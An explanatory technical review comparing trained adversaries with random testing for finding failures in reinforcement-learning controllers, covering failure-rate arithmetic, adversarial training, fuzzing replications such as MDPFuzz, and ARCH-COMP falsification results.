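# Trained adversaries versus random testing for finding failures in learned controllers

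## Learned controllers, failures, and the two ways of testing them

A learned controller takes measurements from a physical or simulated system and returns the next action, using parameters set by training instead of by an engineer's equations. It is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulator and receives a number, called the reward, after each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Researchers have trained controllers this way to make simulated robots walk, to follow another car at a safe distance and to land a simulated spacecraft. Anyone who plans to rely on such a controller needs to know when it fails and how often. They can run it on many randomly chosen cases and count the failures, or they can train a second learner, called an adversary, whose reward rises when the controller does badly.

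### A controller that balances a pole

Cart-pole is the usual teaching example, and the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents a standard version. A free hinge joins an upright pole to a cart that slides along a frictionless track. The state consists of four numbers, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the controller reads the state and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, and the simulator computes the next state. A run, called an episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or 500 steps have passed. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the maximum score is 500.

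A tester also needs a failure criterion. Here, a run fails if the pole falls or the cart goes out of bounds, and succeeds if it reaches step 500. Average reward can hide rare failures almost completely. Suppose a controller balances the pole for all 500 steps in 199 out of 200 episodes and drops it after ten steps in the other. Its average score is about 497.5, above the reward threshold of 475 that the Farama page sets, but it still fails once in every 200 runs. Testers therefore count failures directly, using a criterion they choose before testing begins.

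In software testing, a test case is the situation in which the episode starts, and a test oracle is the check that labels the outcome a pass or a fail. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated spaceship that starts high up with little fuel, where the oracle checks that it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. Failure criteria differ between tasks, and some are strict. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a crash when a two-legged walker falls within 300 steps, but also when a small car merely needs more than 200 steps to climb out of a valley.

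In cart-pole, the controller receives the whole state. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the more general case, where the controller receives only observations, which may leave out part of the state. This matters for testing because an adversary can exploit differences between the actual state and what the controller observes.

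### Random testing and its arithmetic

Random testing runs the controller on cases drawn independently from a fixed distribution, called the test distribution. Earlier results don't affect which cases are chosen later. The cart-pole simulator has a built-in test distribution, in which each of the four starting numbers is drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the general version compactly. Let $x$ be the starting condition, and let $Z$ stand for all the randomness in the controller and its surroundings that the tester neither sets nor observes. The outcome of an episode is $c(x, Z)$, which equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then the average outcome

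$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)]$$

when $X$ comes from the test distribution. Standard cart-pole has no randomness after the start, so with a controller that always answers the same state with the same push, every starting state either always fails or never does. The failure rate is simply the share of the four-dimensional box of starting states from which the pole ends up falling.

A failure rate therefore depends on both the controller and the test distribution. In the Farama simulator, a tester can widen the starting range from ±0.05 to ±0.1. This makes the box of possible starting states sixteen times as large, and the failure rate may jump even though the controller is unchanged. For a car or an aircraft, testers have to build the distribution from expert knowledge or recorded data, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical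 Systems*.

Now suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the tester runs $N$ independent episodes. Each one passes with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them pass, and the tester sees nothing wrong, is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the probability of seeing none in $N$ episodes, $(1-p)^N$, must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives $N \approx 3/p$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate of 0.005, or one episode in 200, therefore requires about 600 episodes, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

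| Episodes run | Chance of seeing no failure, $p = 0.005$ | Chance of seeing no failure, $p = 1/100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 99.9% |
| 600 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 37% |
| 300,000 | practically zero | 5% |

Whether 300,000 episodes is a lot depends on how long each one is. A cart-pole episode is very short. If each episode were five minutes of simulated driving, 600 episodes would total 50 hours, and 300,000 would total 25,000 hours, or almost three years.

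(Readers who go to Uesato and colleagues for this arithmetic should know about a slip in their appendix. They correctly derive that $c/p$ episodes miss every failure with probability about $e^{-c}$, but then put the chance of missing everything after $2/p$ episodes at more than 50 percent. It is $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5 percent.)

By the same formula, a tester who has run $N$ episodes without a failure can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. This means that if the true rate were $3/N$ or higher, $N$ episodes would pass without a failure at most one time in twenty. The bound is 0.5 percent after 600 failure-free episodes and 1 in 100,000 after 300,000. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its accident rate is below one in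 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident.

The derivation holds for a neural network of any size and for starting conditions described by any number of variables. It assumes that the draws are independent, that the test distribution matches the one that matters, and that the controller stays the same throughout, so a tester who retrains the controller partway through has to restart the count.

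Seeing one failure takes far fewer episodes than measuring how often failures happen. The typical relative error of an estimated failure rate is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. After $3/p$ episodes, with three failures expected, the error is still nearly 60 percent, and reducing it to 10 percent takes $100/p$ episodes. The $3/p$ formula also applies to each kind of failure separately. A controller might tip over to the left once in 200 episodes and run off the track once in 100,000. Six hundred random tests will probably find the first failure and almost certainly miss the second.

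### What an adversary may control

Corso and colleagues define an adversary as whatever chooses the disturbances, meaning outside influences on the system, to make the system violate its safety requirement. The adversary is usually a testing tool rather than a real attacker, and the failures it can find depend on what the tester allows it to change.

The mildest option is to let the adversary choose only the starting condition, which in cart-pole is four numbers. Random testing could also have drawn any case the adversary can pick.

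A stronger adversary applies forces while the episode runs. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let an adversary push on the pole of an inverted pendulum, a close relative of cart-pole, with a two-dimensional force at every step. Over a 500-step episode, the adversary must choose 1,000 numbers, compared with four for a starting state. Such an adversary is therefore normally a controller itself, which reads the current state and returns the next push instead of searching through whole sequences. The tester must also cap the force, because knocking the pole over with a large enough force shows very little about the controller. Pinto and colleagues point out that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the task from succeeding.

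The adversary can also be another agent in the scene. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020), the adversary drives the car in front and the controller under test drives the car behind. The adversary can affect the follower only by braking at up to 6 metres per second squared or accelerating at up to 2.

Finally, an adversary may falsify the controller's observations. Gross and colleagues give the example of a simulated spaceship in which only the altitude reading is changed. The reading is too high, so the controller fires the thrusters late and the ship crashes. Schott and colleagues divide the whole literature into adversaries that alter observations and adversaries that alter how the environment behaves. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language introduction groups sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and conditions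 such as the weather together as disturbances. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to forget how different these powers are.

An adversary also needs a reward. The simplest is pass or fail at the end of the episode. A graded reward measures how close the episode came to failure, for instance by the largest angle the pole reached or the smallest gap between two cars. Kuutti and colleagues give their adversary more reward as the following car gets closer, well before any collision.

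An adversary's failures are also less informative about how often the controller fails. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Random testing does the first and third in the same run, since the share of failing episodes is an estimate of the failure rate. If an adversary learns to make a controller fail in nine episodes out of ten, this shows that failures exist, but the nine-in-ten figure reflects the adversary's choices. Estimating the controller's failure rate from it requires correcting for how likely those choices were in the first place.

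### Joint training, fresh adversaries and search

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for at least three arrangements, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

In joint training, the controller and the adversary learn in the same run. Pinto and colleagues use this approach in robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which aims to produce a more robust controller. The controller, which they call the protagonist, learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed protagonist, and the cycle repeats. Any failures found during training belong to versions of the protagonist that further training may already have replaced. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the same alternation with an adversary that alters observations.

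A fresh adversary learns from scratch against a frozen controller, whose parameters no longer change. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) justifies freezing the controller by citing ordinary practice in safety-critical engineering, where people validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also simplifies the adversary's problem. The controller becomes part of the adversary's environment, like gravity or friction, so a game between two learners becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) works through this reduction for an adversary that adds a small error to each of the controller's actions, then recovers joint training by alternately training the adversary and the controller.

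The two arrangements often appear one after the other in a single paper, which is probably why people confuse them. Both *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) build the controller by training a protagonist jointly with an adversary. They test it only in the final evaluation, where they freeze the protagonist and optimise an adversary against it.

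Search over test cases doesn't train a second agent. The main example is fuzzing, a software testing technique that runs a program on many altered inputs. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version. The fuzzer starts with a pool of random starting states. It picks one, favouring states where a small change makes a large difference to the total reward, alters it slightly and runs the controller. If the controller fails, the fuzzer records the case. If the controller passes but scores lower than it did from the original state, the fuzzer adds the altered state to the pool. Unlike random testing, this method uses earlier results to choose new tests.

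The method of Uesato and colleagues falls between random testing and a trained adversary. They train a predictor that estimates, from a starting condition alone, how likely the controller is to fail. They then draw many starting conditions from the test distribution and run the controller only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. They call this an adversary, but no second agent acts during the episode. Any success of the method is therefore evidence for learned test selection, but little evidence for training an opponent that acts against the controller.

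### The claim at issue

With the terms in place, the claim that divides the two camps fits in a sentence:

*For a frozen controller, a failure criterion set in advance and a fixed total number of episodes, including all those spent on training the adversary, a trained adversary is more likely to find at least one failure than random testing that draws from the same starting conditions and disturbances.*

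In principle, one can compare trained adversaries with random testing by running each method many times on the same controller and measuring how often it finds a failure. The same comparison works for an adversary trained jointly with the controller, provided that it is tested against the finished controller and its training episodes are included in the episode count.

The failure rate and the episode budget determine how much an adversary can improve on random testing. At a failure rate of 0.005 and a budget of 600 episodes, random testing finds at least one failure 95 percent of the time, so even a perfect adversary could add only five percentage points. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a budget of 10,000 episodes, random testing finds one less than 10 percent of the time, which leaves room for an improvement of more than 90 points. But learning is also very hard for the adversary at that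 rate, because if it begins by trying cases more or less at random, it should expect only about 0.1 failures in the entire budget to learn from.

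## The case that a trained adversary finds what random testing misses

A tester that learns from each episode could in principle steer towards rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Several groups have argued this, starting from different concerns.

### Where the argument comes from

Uesato and colleagues warn that a clean record in random tests can create "a false sense of safety" when failures are rare. For their simulated humanoid, reliably finding a failure by random testing would have taken more episodes than training the controller did. Their learned predictor of failure is meant to find failures in fewer episodes.

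Kuutti and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary traffic seldom produces the situations in which collisions are likely, so testing in it takes a long time to reach them. Their adversary creates such situations deliberately, and it caused collisions with controllers that had completed ten hours of partly randomised driving without one.

Pinto and colleagues argue that there can be more possible disturbances than actions open to the controller, so any practical sample covers them thinly. They also consider average performance the wrong target, because a controller with a good average can still fail badly when conditions change. They want it to do well in its worst few percent of runs, a target known as conditional value at risk. An adversary that minimises the controller's reward finds those runs because, in their words, it "learns to sample hard examples". The cap on the adversary's force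 acts like the choice of percentile, since a stronger adversary produces a worse set of runs. Pinto and colleagues want the hard examples for training, but they are just as useful for testing.

Reinforcement learning tends to exploit any flaw in its environment that earns reward, which is a problem when someone wants it to do a job properly. *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, an Interconnects blog post aimed at companies that build autonomous systems, suggests using this tendency to find bugs. If the controller is part of the learner's environment, the learner will exploit the controller's flaws.

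*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning method that searches for the most likely path to a failure. In tests of a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case.

*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) tests an adversary named Alice, which proposes changes to the scene around a robot that runs a program named Bob. Of Alice's proposed scenes, 56.0 percent made Bob fail at least two trials out of three, compared with 18.8 percent of uniformly random changes. But Alice could read Bob's code, and a version that saw only Bob's trajectories reached 26.4 percent. Most of the lead therefore came from reading the program, and a neural network has nothing as readable. Over the full history of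 proposals, the version without the code had a larger lead over random changes, with 25.3 percent against 4.0 percent.

### Why sequences matter

The argument is strongest for disturbances that act throughout an episode, because their effect depends on how they combine. An example small enough to work out by hand shows this.

Suppose a controller tries to hold some quantity $x$ at zero, and that the controller and the system together obey

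$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is an outside push between −0.1 and 0.1. Without pushes, the controller removes 5 percent of the remaining deviation at every step. An episode starts at $x = 0$ and lasts 200 steps, and it fails if $x$ leaves the range from −1 to 1.

The largest single push moves $x$ only a tenth of the way to failure. But a push of 0.1 at every step adds up faster than the controller can remove it. After $n$ steps,

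$$x_n = 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{\,n-1}) = 2\,(1 - 0.95^{\,n}).$$

This gives 0.973 at step 13 and 1.025 at step 14, so the controller fails at step 14.

A random tester instead draws each push independently and uniformly from the same range, so pushes to the left largely cancel pushes to the right. A uniform push between −0.1 and 0.1 has variance $0.2^2/12 \approx 0.00333$. Each step multiplies the variance of $x$ by $0.95^2$ and adds 0.00333, so the variance climbs towards the solution of $v = 0.9025\,v + 0.00333$, which is about 0.0342. The standard deviation is then about 0.185, which puts the failure limit 5.4 standard deviations away.

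A steady push builds up to a deviation 20 times its own size, while independent pushes typically produce one only 3.2 times theirs.

How often do independent pushes cross the limit? The standard deviation alone doesn't settle this, since some distributions have heavy tails. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual bound for sums of bounded variables, allows a failure probability of up to 1.5 percent at each step, which is useless over 200 steps. A sharper bound is available because the pushes are uniform. Mathematicians call a variable sub-Gaussian if a normal distribution's tails bound its own, and the variance of that normal distribution may have to be larger than the variable's. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, prove that for a uniform variable it doesn't, and that the same holds for sums of independent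 uniform variables of different widths. Here $x_n$ is exactly such a sum, with older pushes shrunk by powers of 0.95. So at any step

$$P(|x_n| > 1) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2 \times 0.0342}\right) \approx 9 \times 10^{-7},$$

which is less than one in a million. Adding up this bound over 200 steps gives at most 0.00018 per episode, or fewer than 1 failure in 5,000 episodes. The true rate is lower still, because a normal distribution with this spread would exceed the limits only about 6 times in 100 million, and bounded pushes have thinner tails than that.

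An adversary can make the controller fail in every episode with a simple rule, which is to push $x$ further in the direction it has already deviated. It can discover this rule if its reward grows with the size of the deviation. Suppose its pushes average 0.01 instead of zero early in training. Then $x$ settles around 0.2, the reward goes up, and the learning algorithm strengthens the bias, long before any episode fails. If the reward depended only on whether the controller passed or failed, the controller would typically pass for thousands of episodes and the adversary's reward would stay the same.

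The adversary that Pinto and colleagues trained on the inverted pendulum behaved this way. When the cart was still and the pole was tilting, the adversary pushed to increase the tilt. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, it pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up more to stay under the pole. Pushing against the motion would have worked less well, because the controller could have slowed the cart and steadied the pole. Timing also mattered in car following, where one learned strategy was to brake hard just as the car behind was accelerating to catch up.

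### The random tester's reply

Random testing can easily find the failure in the pushing example if the tester draws one push per episode, uniformly from the same range, and holds it for all 200 steps. Then $x$ approaches 20 times the push, and the controller fails whenever the push exceeds 0.05 in either direction. Half the range exceeds that limit, so about half of all episodes fail, and a set of ten episodes has about a one in a thousand chance of missing the failure. If the push were instead drawn independently at each step, the tester would need more than 15,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

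Neither tester learns anything, and both draw from the same permitted pushes. The difference lies entirely in how they draw them. This means that "better than random testing" is close to meaningless until one knows how the tester built the random tests. (Neither failure rate describes the controller in use, either, unless real disturbances happen to behave that way. Steady wind resembles the held push, and rapid jitter resembles the independent ones.)

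In *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) begin their search with constant input signals and let the signals change at more points only if the simpler ones don't produce a failure. Good test design also helps when the tester controls only the starting condition. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) place each new test in a sparsely tested part of the range and prioritize conditions that make the task hard, such as a high starting speed in cart-pole. Without training an adversary, their method cut testing effort by more than half compared with plain random testing.

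Holding the push works in this system because a push to the right now always leaves $x$ further right later, so the worst sequence is the largest push repeated. The proof in *On the optimal control problem for a class of monotone bilinear systems* (2016) uses a general result of this kind, that in a linear system where positive inputs produce only positive responses, the worst disturbance of a given average power is constant.

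The held push no longer causes failure when the coefficient changes sign, giving $x_{t+1} = -0.95\,x_t + w_t$. This equation describes a controller that overcorrects, so each deviation returns on the other side at almost its full size. A held push now cancels most of its own effect on the next step, and $x$ never goes beyond 0.1. A push of 0.1 that switches direction at every step causes failure at step 14, as the held push did before the sign change.

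| How the pushes are chosen | Episodes that fail, $x' = 0.95x + w$ | Episodes that fail, $x' = -0.95x + w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at every step | fewer than 1 in 5,000 | fewer than 1 in 5,000 |
| One random push, held | about half | none |
| One random push, direction switched every step | none | about half |
| Full push, in the worse direction given the current $x$ | all | all |

An adversary that sees $x$ can learn the right rule for either system from the same reward, so nobody has to work out in advance which system it faces. The random tester can also find failures in both systems by holding the push in half the episodes and switching it in the other half. About a quarter of all episodes then fail in each system. But this depends on having a short list of patterns to try. Silvetti and colleagues give a toy requirement that an input signal violates only if it stays low until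 time 0.51 and is high from time 0.55 onwards. No constant signal violates it, and a tester who uses evenly spaced change points needs nine of them before one falls between those two times.

A walking robot probably has a long list. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tried something very close to the held push on a simulated four-legged robot, which they commanded to walk forward on flat ground. They capped the force at 100 newtons along each axis and ran four standard tests:

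1. a random push held constant
2. random pushes that changed every two seconds
3. pushes at full strength in random directions, which also changed every two seconds
4. a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. Under the same cap, an adversary that chose its pushes based on the robot's current state made it fall every time.

This is the best evidence that the adversary's advantage can hold against a better random tester, though the comparison is uneven because the adversary's success rate leaves out its training episodes. A failure that occurs once in 2,000 random trials could also easily be missed in 1,000. The learned attacks help explain the gap. When training didn't encourage smooth attacks, the adversary tended to jump between extreme values, which looks more like the switching push than the held one.

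Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to make the robot fall. Each had five minutes with joysticks that pushed the robot and altered its sideways and turning commands, and only three succeeded. A controller trained against random forces of up to 100 newtons, changing five times a second, withstood larger learned pushes than one without that training, but an adversary with the same maximum force still made the robot fall.

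### What has to be true for the adversary to win

A trained adversary is most useful when failures are rare but reachable. If failures are common, random testing finds them too. If the cap on the push in the first system were 0.05 instead of 0.1, a steady push would bring $x$ ever closer to 1 without crossing it, and there would be no failure for any method to find. At a cap of 0.06, a steady push causes failure at step 35, while independent pushes do so in fewer than one episode in $10^{15}$. An adversary therefore has a large advantage over a tester who redraws the push at every step, but a tester who draws one push and holds it would still see failures in one episode in six.

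The adversary also needs a signal to guide it towards failures, and a good controller may provide very little. Lin and colleagues point out that every successful cart-pole test earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish near failures from easy successes. Uesato and colleagues address this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the controller, which fail more often. This works only if the finished controller fails in related ways.

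Shi and colleagues trained an adversary on the negative of the controller's own reward, as the Interconnects post suggests, but it failed to make their walking robot fall. Much of the controller's reward concerned how well the robot walked, so the adversary learned to make it walk badly. The adversary succeeded when they instead penalized it for every step the robot stayed up and gave it graded rewards for making the robot tilt, shake and overload its joints. This version converged after 240 training iterations. Without the rewards for tilting and shaking, it still succeeded but took 650.

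Learning must also cost less than it saves. Suppose random testing finds a failure with probability $p$ per episode, and an adversary that has trained for $T$ episodes finds one with probability $q$. If no failure turns up during training, the adversary comes out ahead on average when

$$T + \frac{1}{q} < \frac{1}{p}.$$

In the first pushing example, the adversary can reach $q = 1$. When random testing uses independent pushes, $1/p$ is more than 5,000, so the adversary has thousands of episodes to learn a very simple rule. When random testing uses held pushes, $1/p$ is 2, and the adversary has to train in less than one episode to beat it. Since nobody knows $p$ beforehand, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the adversarial method, which limits the loss to a factor of two if the adversary is useless.

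Finally, the failures have to be worth fixing, and an adversary with enough freedom will find some that aren't. The Interconnects post describes a hypothetical adversary that designs objects for a robot arm to sort, and calls shapes that the robot can't pick up at all "not that interesting". Testers can limit the adversary's actions, as Kuutti and colleagues did when they capped the lead car's acceleration and braking, or they can build the limit into the reward. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a driving adversary that earns reward only for failures that meet formal validity criteria. It found more valid failures than an adversary rewarded for every failure, on the same budget.

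Shi and colleagues checked more directly by testing an attack on a real robot. They altered a stronger controller's orientation estimates and movement commands, limiting the orientation error to 3 degrees because the robot's own estimates were sometimes off by nearly that much on flat indoor ground. The attack destabilised both the simulated robot and the real one, but it failed on both when they reduced the limit to 2 degrees.

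Even a realistic failure may not be the most useful one to find. A researcher who works on adversarial environments for robots commented under the Interconnects post that covering more of the rare cases could be more useful than finding harder ones in settings such as self-driving.

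## The case for random testing as the standard to beat

A tester who has a simulator can start random testing at once, without training anything or choosing a learning rate. Every episode can run on a separate machine because none depends on the result of another. An adversary uses some episodes for learning, and it has to find enough extra failures afterward to make up for them. Random testing is the standard to beat because it is easy to run and its results are easy to interpret, even if it misses the rarest failures. Anyone proposing a more elaborate method should have to show that it does better.

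### Tuning, parallel runs and clean records

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) compares a testing tool called OGAN with uniform random search and eleven other tools. OGAN illustrates the extra work a learned method requires. It trains one neural network to predict how close a test will come to failure, and a second to propose tests that the first predicts will come close. Peltomäki and Porres chose the two networks' learning rates from eight candidate values, kept the pair that did best across their benchmarks, and then reported results on those same benchmarks. They used one pair for every benchmark, which is more restrained than tuning for each, but the limit of 1,500 tests per run doesn't count any tests they ran to find that pair.

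OGAN also retrains both networks after every guided test, so those tests have to run one after another. Random episodes can run in parallel, so 100 machines can finish 5,000 of them in the time one machine takes to run 50.

A learned method can also settle on one kind of failure. Peltomäki and Porres note that OGAN's second network ends up proposing quite similar tests, which they accept because they need only one failure. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes WOGAN, a different algorithm they designed for testers who want several failures. They compared the variety of its tests with that of a uniform random sample, which they treat as the upper limit, and found the two typically about equal. So a learned method can produce varied tests, but random testing does so without special design.

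The methods differ most when they find no failures. After $N$ random tests without a failure, a tester still has the bound of about $3/N$ on the failure rate. A method that chooses its own tests gives no such bound, because it may have searched badly.

In ten runs of 1,500 tests each, OGAN failed to find a violation of a requirement on the distances between simulated cars that chase one another. Had all 15,000 tests been random, they would have put the failure rate below 1 in 5,000. But OGAN draws only about a quarter of its tests at random, and only those 3,750 or so support an upper bound on the failure rate, of about 1 in 1,250. A tool called ForeSee did find a violation, in nine out of ten runs.

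*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) reports the same pattern for learned controllers, including ones trained by reinforcement learning for cruise control. It compared four search algorithms, and each could not make at least one controller fail that another algorithm could. Trained adversaries can also miss failures. If Shi and colleagues had stopped at their first adversary, which was unsuccessful, their tests would have misleadingly shown no failures.

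A clean random record, for its part, leaves open whether rarer failures exist.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

Many papers on guided testing never compare it with random testing. For example, Qi Pang and colleagues published MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for learned controllers, in 2022 and compared it only with a stripped-down version of itself. Mazouni and Gotlieb rebuilt both versions from the published description and added the missing random-testing baseline.

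The stripped-down version is the simple fuzzer described earlier, which alters old starting states slightly and keeps those that lower the controller's reward. MDPFuzz adds coverage guidance, which is its signature feature. It also keeps a starting state if the episode that followed looked unlike earlier episodes. To measure this, it estimates the density

$$d = f(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{M-1}\frac{g(s_{k-1}, s_k)}{f(s_{k-1})},$$

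where $s_0, s_1, \dots$ are the states that the episode passed through and $M$ is their number. Two statistical models fitted to earlier episodes supply the densities, $f$ for single states and $g$ for pairs of successive states. A low $d$ marks the episode as new.

Mazouni and Gotlieb used seven tasks. Four came from the original paper: aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), a two-legged walker, driving in the CARLA simulator, and Coop Navi, in which several agents navigate together. They added cart-pole, a taxi on a grid, and Lunar Lander, in which the controller must land a spacecraft safely. Each method had 5,000 tests per run, including the fuzzers' initial random sampling. They ran each experiment with five random seeds, or three for CARLA.

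Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. On Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well.

This is good evidence for guided search, but it bears only indirectly on whether a method finds *at least one* failure. Lunar Lander was by far the hardest task, and its controller failed in about 0.5 percent of cases. At that rate, 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 80 billion. Random testing would therefore have found a failure in practically every run of every task. The fuzzers found more failures, but a fuzzer that makes new tests by slightly altering old ones may find many that are nearly the same.

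The results show some sign of this. Mazouni and Gotlieb projected the failures from each task onto a flat map that tries to keep similar cases together. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures from random testing spread widely over the map, while those from the fuzzers clustered in areas that random testing covered less. In ACAS Xu, each method seemed to find some failures that the others missed, and in the other four tasks the maps looked alike. Such maps are rough guides at best, especially for CARLA, where 406 numbers describe each starting situation.

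The tie on Lunar Lander is harder to explain. The failures were clustered, with a dense region in one corner of the input space, but the fuzzers failed to exploit it. Mazouni and Gotlieb had suspected that the failures were scattered evenly, which would have left a fuzzer with no dense region to move towards. They checked this by running the controller on an even grid of four million points. This was almost exhaustive because the landscape was held fixed and only two numbers varied, the horizontal and vertical parts of the initial force on the spacecraft. Mazouni and Gotlieb call the fuzzers' failure a limitation of searching by mutation but do not identify its cause.

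Coverage guidance didn't help on any task. The stripped-down fuzzer found at least as many failures as the full MDPFuzz on every task, with 33 percent more in CARLA and an average of 175 percent more in ACAS Xu. It was also faster. On every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent more time computing coverage than running the controller. Of the 20 combinations of settings tried for the statistical models, none was clearly best.

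The formula may be part of the trouble. Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most values of $d$ were either close to zero or practically infinite, as tends to happen when hundreds of ratios are multiplied together. The product of 400 ratios is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ if each is 1.1, and about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ if each is 0.9. With values this extreme, $d$ can't distinguish finely between episodes by how new they are.

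Why, then, did the original evaluation favour coverage guidance? Mazouni and Gotlieb also examined the original code and found several bugs:

- In Coop Navi, the program stored references to starting states instead of copies. The simulator changes a state as the episode runs, so the pool filled up with states in which episodes had already ended, and tests that started from them were very short.
- Also in Coop Navi, the program computed the slightly altered states that it needed for measuring sensitivity, but never loaded them into the simulator.
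- In the walking task, the lines that should have made each new test differ from the old one were switched off, and about one test in five was an exact copy.

The code for the stripped-down fuzzer was missing from three of the four tasks. In the fourth, it computed coverage values it didn't use. Pang and colleagues gave each method twelve hours instead of a fixed number of tests, so this needless computation would have left the fuzzer time for fewer tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison ran it this way.

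With the bugs fixed, the simpler fuzzer beat MDPFuzz on three of the four original tasks. When Mazouni and Gotlieb left Coop Navi only partly repaired, the original result reappeared, which suggests that the bugs were present in the first evaluation. Random testing needs far less code, so there are fewer places for such bugs to go unnoticed.

### Random sampling in a competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that check computer-controlled physical systems, provides a broader comparison. In its falsification category, each tool looks for an input signal that makes a simulated system violate a written requirement, such as "the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds". A formula turns the requirement into a graded score. In this example, the score is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds, and a negative score is a violation.

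*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) tabulates the 2025 ARCH-COMP results for 21 requirements, including those for uniform random sampling. Each tool had ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. Random sampling found a violation in all ten runs on 12 requirements, in some runs on three and in none on six. For every requirement, at least one tool found a violation in all ten runs. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report on the 2026 edition in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

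Picking the best tool for each requirement after seeing the results usually makes the tools look better than they are. It makes little difference here because one tool, FReaK, was the best on 20 of the 21 requirements.

For eight of the requirements, the table shows how many of ten runs succeeded and the average number of simulations in the successful runs. The last column gives the results for a language model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested as a new kind of search tool, with a limit of 100 simulations per run.

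| Requirement | Random sampling | Best 2025 tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car's speed) | 0 | 10, after 4.8 | 10, after 1.0 |
| AT6b (car's speed at low engine speed) | 10, after 251.3 | 10, after 6.2 | 10, after 4.7 |
| F16 (aircraft's altitude) | 0 | 10, after 1.0 | 10, after 1.0 |
| CC5 (chasing cars) | 10, after 28.5 | 10, after 31.4 | 10, after 17.1 |
| NN (neural network, magnet) | 10, after 38.6 | 10, after 2.0 | 1, after 97.0 |
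| NN-beta (same, looser tolerance) | 0 | 10, after 30.9 | 0 |
| NNx (same, first three seconds) | 0 | 10, after 192.3 | 10, after 1.0 |
| SC (neural network, steam condenser) | 0 | 10, after 45.1 | 0 |

Only the last four requirements concern neural-network controllers, and random sampling did worse on them than on the rest. It succeeded reliably on one of the four, compared with 11 of the other 17. Four cases are too few for a general conclusion, but the total of 12 successes out of 21, which could be quoted in favour of random testing, comes almost entirely from systems without a learned controller.

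The magnet controller in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) adjusts the current in a coil so that a magnet floats at a reference position, which the tester can move between 1 and 3. Whenever the magnet is too far from the reference, it must return within two seconds and then stay close for one second. In NN, "too far" means more than 0.005 plus 3 percent of the reference. NN-beta raises the 3 percent to 4 percent.

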